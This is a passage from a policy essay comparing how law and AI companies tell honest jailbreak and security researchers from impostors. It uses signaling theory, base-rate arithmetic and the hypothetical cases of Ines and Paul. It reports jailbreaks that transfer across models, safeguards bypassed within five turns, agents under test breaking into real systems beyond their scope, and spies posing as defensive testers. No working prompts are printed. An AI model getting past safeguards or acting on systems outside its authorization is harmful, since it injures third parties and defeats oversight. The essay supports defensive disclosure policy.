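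A conviction seems less likely than an investigation. The basic hacking offenses in Britain and the United States require intent, and a researcher could argue that they never meant the agent to touch anyone else's system. That argument would depend on complete logs showing that the agent had picked the target by itself. It would be much weaker if the instructions had encouraged the agent to use any means available. Britain's planned legal defense wouldn't help, because it would cover only scanning by accredited people.

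AISI has kept its place as a tester, and White's December letter still describes Anthropic's work with the institute as an important collaboration. AISI deserves somewhat better treatment than a lone researcher would get, because it was able to stop every run still in progress within an hour, reach the right people at GitHub and share its transcripts with the developer. A lone researcher who can't do these things is a greater danger to strangers. But one who kept full logs, shut the agent down within the hour and wrote to GitHub that afternoon would have responded about as well as AISI did, and could still lose their accounts and have the police take their computer.

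## Which criteria separate researchers from impostors

Institutions would probably treat AISI and that lone researcher differently because they consider who people are as well as what they did. Ten criteria keep coming up in hacking law, platform research and AI companies' programs. Several are nearly useless for spotting impostors, who can meet them as easily as honest researchers can.

### Costly signals

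Employers can see how much education an applicant has, but not how productive they will be. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed that education can separate better workers from weaker ones even if it doesn't make anyone more productive, as long as the better workers find it easier to get.

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Any given level of education costs the better workers half as much as the weaker ones. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a set level and 1 to everyone else, so reaching it raises a worker's pay by 1. If that level costs weaker workers 1.2 and better workers 0.6, only the better workers will reach it. If it cost everyone 0.6, all the workers would reach it and the employer couldn't use it to tell them apart.

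A higher bar isn't necessarily better. If the employer raised the level until the burden on the two groups, in money, time and trouble, was 1.8 and 0.9, the change would exclude no one else, and the burden on the better workers would rise by half.

Honest researchers taking a good-faith test are like Spence's better workers. But his workers all gain the same amount by passing, while an impostor may gain far more than a researcher. Suppose access to a model is worth $1,000 to a researcher and $50,000 to a thief. A requirement can keep out the thief without losing the researcher only if it costs the thief more than 50 times as much as it costs the researcher. A fee or a long form can't do that. The requirement has to take away something the thief needs and the researcher doesn't, such as the secrecy of a flaw.

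Spence used the term "indices", rather than "signals", for traits that people can't change, such as age. OpenAI uses an index when it excludes under-18s from Daybreak. An honest 16-year-old can do nothing to qualify, and age is a poor guide to intent.

### The ten criteria compared

| Criterion | Evidence | When someone can check it | How an impostor meets it | Honest people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
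| Registration or accreditation | Public register, certificates | Before testing | Earns it, or uses a qualified person's account | Hobbyists, teenagers, people who need a pseudonym |
| Affiliation | Contract, confirmation from the institution | Before | Holds a real post, or invents one | Independent testers |
| Disclosed funding | Declaration, contracts, bank records | Declaration before, records usually after | Leaves out a client | People whose funders insist on secrecy |
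| Stated purpose | Application, test plan, notes | Before, but hard to confirm | Gives an acceptable reason | People with mixed motives or an accidental find |
| Authorized scope | The owner's permission, compared with logs | Before and during | Lists a victim's system as their own | Uninvited volunteers |
| Harm minimization | Logs from the tested system | During and after | Takes only the one item they want | People whose test goes wrong |
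| Prompt reporting | Times of discovery and report | After | Reports the flaw and also sells it | People who can't find the right address |
| Delayed publication | Dates of report and publication | After | Stays quiet, as they would anyway | People who warn the public after a company ignores them |
| Data deletion | A signed promise, rarely more | Hardly ever | Keeps a second copy | People who keep transcripts to test the fix |
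| No demand for payment | Messages, payment records | After | Gets paid by somebody else | Freelancers who live on bounties |

### What an institution can check beforehand

Accreditation is about equally hard for an honest tester and an impostor to get, since they sit the same exams. But the honest tester can expect to use the title for a whole career, while the impostor may lose it after one theft. The risk of losing it deters impostors only if someone is likely to catch them. Even GCHQ's much stricter vetting did not stop one employee from committing a serious hacking offense.

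Affiliation is easy to fake when nobody calls the institution. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that a China-aligned group impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal AI policy experts' logins. Documents are weaker evidence than they seem. *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that North Korean workers get remote jobs using false identities and "laptop farms", where a helper keeps the employer's computers running in the expected country. Someone hired this way has a genuine employment contract in a false name, and an employment contract is one of the proofs the EU accepts from vetted researchers.

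Kogan held a real post at Cambridge, so he didn't have to fake an affiliation. Affiliation will remain weak evidence of good faith unless host institutions have to answer for their people's outside projects.

Most honest researchers can declare their funding in a few minutes. An impostor has to either name the client and fail the check, or tell a lie that bank records could later expose. Kogan would have faced this choice.

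An impostor can state a legitimate purpose as easily as a researcher can. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes spies who claimed to be doing defensive testing and targeted roughly thirty organizations. A detailed test plan, such as Longpre and colleagues proposed, constrains an attacker more, because they have to stay within it.

Permission from the system's owner is probably the strongest evidence of good faith available before a test. A consultant can get it from a client with one email, while a thief would have to deceive or bribe someone at the victim's company. AI companies lose most of the value of this evidence when they accept an applicant's word that the owner has agreed, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do.

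### What shows up later

Harm minimization helps distinguish researchers from impostors when a crime depends on taking a large volume of data, as the extortion of Uber did. It works less well when an attacker wants a single item. The startup Hacktron AI used Claude to help exploit flaws at OpenAI, compromised employee accounts and reached an internal code repository. It earned a $6,500 bounty (Waqas, 2026, *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*). A spy who wanted OpenAI's code could have taken the same steps, but would not have reported them to OpenAI.

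Prompt reporting comes closest to meeting Spence's condition, because a researcher only has to send an email, while a thief who reports a flaw can no longer use it once the owner fixes it. But some honest people don't report. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how chatbots' safeguards hold up over long conversations, covered models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It notified none of the companies before publication, because the framings that worked were already widely known, and it withheld the exact prompts.

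Others try to report their findings but get little response. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes writing to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again in May without getting meaningful feedback. The team then emailed individual researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers, and one answered. OpenAI replied to their report within days. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that 96 of 264 AI vendors had no disclosure channel. A fair rule would therefore give credit for a dated attempt to report.

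Institutions have good reason to require a delay before publication, because it protects users, but they shouldn't treat compliance as evidence of good faith. A thief never wanted to publish, so waiting 90 days is no sacrifice, while a researcher risks losing credit for the discovery and gives up some leverage over the company. Requiring data deletion has the same flaw, because the impostor keeps a copy while the honest researcher gives up evidence.

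A ban on asking for money would stop an extortionist but not someone who sells the flaw elsewhere, and it would be hardest on freelancers. A narrower rule against threats, such as demanding payment in return for silence, would not burden honest people. Some researchers give up any claim to payment anyway, as *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models, did.

### When a check is worth having

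Much of the best evidence of good faith appears only after testing begins, so a company deciding whom to admit has to rely on weaker evidence and will refuse some honest people.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to a model with looser safeguards, and 100 of them are malicious. A check that passes 90% of the honest applicants and stops 80% of the malicious ones would refuse 990 honest people to stop 80 impostors, and would admit the other 20. Impostors would make up about 1 in 450 of those admitted, down from 1 in 100 applicants.

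The check refuses about 12 honest people for each impostor it stops. It is worth having if an average impostor would do more than 12 times as much harm as an average wrongful refusal. That seems likely for access to a model that can break into company networks, but unlikely for access to an account used to test whether a chatbot gives biased hiring advice.

The number of honest people refused for each impostor stopped depends heavily on how common impostors are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were malicious, the same check would refuse 900 honest people to stop 800 impostors, or roughly one for one. If only 10 were malicious, it would refuse 999 honest people to stop 8 impostors, or about 125 for each. Companies know little about how common impostors are, because those who get through don't reveal themselves.

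With the original 100 impostors, a company would gain more by refusing fewer honest people than by catching more impostors. Stopping 95% of impostors instead of 80% would lower the number of honest people refused per impostor stopped only from about 12 to 10. Passing 99% of honest people instead of 90% would lower it from about 12 to 1.2.

An appeal is one way to admit honest people whom the check refused. If a second review admits nine in ten of them but also a quarter of the refused impostors, another 891 honest people get in, along with 20 more impostors. The appeal is worthwhile unless admitting one impostor does more harm than about 45 wrongful refusals. A company could therefore be generous with appeals over ordinary accounts and much stricter with those over help with biological weapons.

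These figures are accurate only if the same people apply whatever the check requires. In practice, a requirement that is expensive for impostors will also deter some of them from applying, and a tedious one will deter honest people, who won't appear in any count of refusals.

### Disclosure deadlines are already shrinking

AI is shortening the usual 90-day disclosure deadline even for flaws in ordinary software. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, used to give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that the team will now publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The extra 30 days no longer protected users, because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The 90-day period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to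 30 in January 2028.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the disclosure timeline for flaws the company finds in other people's software from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. The company reasons that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so nobody can expect it to stay private for months.

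Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its deadline could expose users to unfixed flaws. They also warned that it could push companies to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, or lead some to give up on the deadline. The workload is heavy. According to a Microsoft presentation described in a ProPublica story in Techdirt's *vulnerabilities* section, Anthropic's Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint collaboration software in April 2026 alone.

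Honest researchers will follow different disclosure deadlines and sometimes miss them. Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws it had reported were past its own 90-day limit and still unpublished, and gave the maintainers 30 more days. The timing of a disclosure is by itself weak evidence of bad faith. Deadlines are even harder to set for flaws in AI models.

### Flaws that several models share

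A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. In *PAST2HARM* (2026), a study of jailbreaks for image generators, attack prompts succeeded more than half the time on a model they had not been written for. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that also worked on leading systems.

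When the same flaw affects several companies, the shortest disclosure deadline effectively applies to all of them, because the first announcement alerts attackers to the flaw in the others. Companies don't coordinate well by default. In late July 2026, the testing firm Irregular told four AI developers that their models had broken into real systems during its tests. The developers disclosed this separately over seven weeks (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). The cause was a faulty test setup rather than a flaw in the models, but a shared jailbreak would need the same coordination.

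Ordinary software has this problem too. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more multi-party disclosures as people use AI to examine the same underlying code. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for flaws that AI finds, which lets the software's maintainers decide who learns first. A jailbreak that works on five rival companies' models has no common maintainer, so someone else would have to set the disclosure date.

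When models share a vulnerability, a tester can more easily minimize harm by developing the attack on a downloaded model and then sending each commercial model just enough requests to confirm that it works.

### Findings that are dangerous in themselves

In ordinary security research, the dangerous information is usually how to break in, which becomes much less useful once users install a fix. A jailbreak can also produce a dangerous answer, such as instructions for making a weapon, that stays dangerous after the developer fixes the model. A publication deadline makes sense for the description of the flaw but not for the answer, which may never be safe to publish.

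*Unvalidated Trust* published its methods, scoring rules and cleaned-up prompts, but shared full transcripts only with the affected companies and with peer reviewers under confidentiality. It also offered reviewers a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the files. Anyone who later sees the files can use the code to check that they haven't changed, so a researcher can prove what they had found without publishing it.

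Minimizing harm means stopping a test as soon as the safeguard has clearly failed. The tester rarely needs the model's complete answer, and may be able to show the flaw using a harmless topic that the model also refuses.

*BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions models refuse, recommends trusted access to some restricted material for verified scientists, under their institution's oversight. It recommends that models refuse another category to almost everyone. Affiliation would then be more useful as a way to supervise the work than as proof of honesty, but requiring it would still exclude people who have no institution.

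### Flaws with no certain fix

A disclosure deadline presses a vendor to fix a flaw, so it makes sense only if the vendor can fix it. *Abuse Risks* quotes Google's view that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI excludes some AI flaws because they "cannot be fixed directly". Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns of conversation and found no model fully resistant (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*).

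A company could keep a jailbreak secret forever if researchers had to wait for a complete fix, but publishing the working prompt after 30 days regardless might give attackers something that nobody could stop. Project Zero's set date avoids arguments over whether a flaw counts as fixed, but the team delays publication when doing so could prevent widespread harm. It has done this five times in 12 years, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Exceptions would probably be much more common for jailbreaks.

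Under a better rule for AI, the researcher could publish on a fixed date what sort of request gets through, how often it works and when each company learned of it. The working prompts could wait until retests show that they mostly fail. Those retests are further attacks on the model, so a safe harbor has to cover them as well as the original discovery.

### When agents do the testing

Agents help people find more flaws. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one. Sending an agent's raw output would be the fastest way to report flaws, but it would overwhelm the recipient. Anthropic's new deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed. A rule requiring researchers to report flaws promptly should likewise leave time for a person to confirm them, perhaps with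 a short early notice like Belgium's.

When a test involves agents, good intentions are also a poor guide to whether it was safe, as AISI's accident showed. Reviewers then have to look for evidence of harm minimization in network settings and saved logs rather than rely on a promise to be careful.

### A careful outsider under every regime

Ines, an imaginary freelance programmer with no university or employer, uses ordinary paid accounts to find a jailbreak that works on five companies' models. She stops after a few requests to each, reports the jailbreak to all five companies within a day and asks for nothing. After 45 days she publishes a description without the prompts on a blog she has updated weekly for two years.

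She mostly doesn't face criminal liability, though the reasons differ by country. In the United States, she may not have broken the hacking law at all, and her conduct fits the 2022 charging policy if a jailbreak counts as a security flaw. The Register of Copyrights thought that jailbreak prompts probably don't bypass a digital lock. Portuguese law would probably protect her if she needed it, as long as she also met its rule on deletion. Belgian law would let her publish only with the national authority's agreement. Britain's planned defense would exclude her both because she isn't accredited and because a jailbreak isn't a scan.

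New Jersey's shield law might well treat her blog as news, but she has no source to protect. Whistleblower laws don't help, since she has no employer. An EU regulator would deny her vetted researcher status because she doesn't belong to a research organization, and that status wouldn't have authorized the jailbreak.

The five companies could each give her a different answer. A company that has adopted HackerOne's AI terms and put its model in scope has promised not to sue her. HackerOne also advises companies not to tie protection to terms that researchers accept when they submit a report, since that leaves it unclear whether their earlier testing is protected. OpenAI's public bounty program excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic might pay her if it had already accepted her into its program and the jailbreak met the program's narrow terms, but she would then need its consent to publish. The EU code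 protects evaluators whom the companies choose, and none of them has chosen her. She could pass Anthropic's identity check for looser cyber safeguards, but that wouldn't permit her to attack the model.

Ines is therefore fairly safe from prosecution, but any of the five could close her account, and she would have no reliable way to get it back.

### An impostor who copies her

In another hypothetical case, Paul finds the same jailbreak. He runs a small security firm that has been registered for over a year, employs two certified testers and has satisfied clients. He keeps a blog, reports to the five companies as quickly as Ines did and asks them for nothing. He also sells the working prompts to a fraud ring, which pays into an account in someone else's name.

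The sale would violate the use clause in the American policy and Portugal's limit on financial gain. But prosecutors in either country would have no reason to look for the payment, because his reports read just like hers. He would also send his notices on time, as Belgium requires. If he were British and held chartered status, the planned defense would cover his scans but not hers. A New Jersey judge would see that he had posted regularly for two years.

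He couldn't become a vetted researcher through his firm alone. If he also had a university post, he could leave the fraud ring off his funding declaration and pass vetting until somebody checked. He would lose HackerOne's protection if the sale came to light, but until then he would appear to qualify. Anthropic's Red Team tier is closed to Ines as an individual but might well admit him, so he could easily end up with more access than she has.

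Prompt reporting is weaker evidence of good faith for AI than for other software, because an impostor who sells a jailbreak loses much less money by reporting it than he would if he sold an ordinary software flaw. Reporting an ordinary flaw would probably ruin the sale, because the flaw would stop working once users installed a fix. A jailbreak may have no complete fix, so his customers could get weeks of use out of it, and he could then sell them a new variant.

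The companies could search the logs of other people's accounts for Paul's unpublished prompts. A similar prompt would prove little, because someone else may have found the same flaw. An exact copy of a long prompt would be a good reason to ask for Paul's records, though Ines would face the same request if a thief had copied one of her prompts from her laptop.
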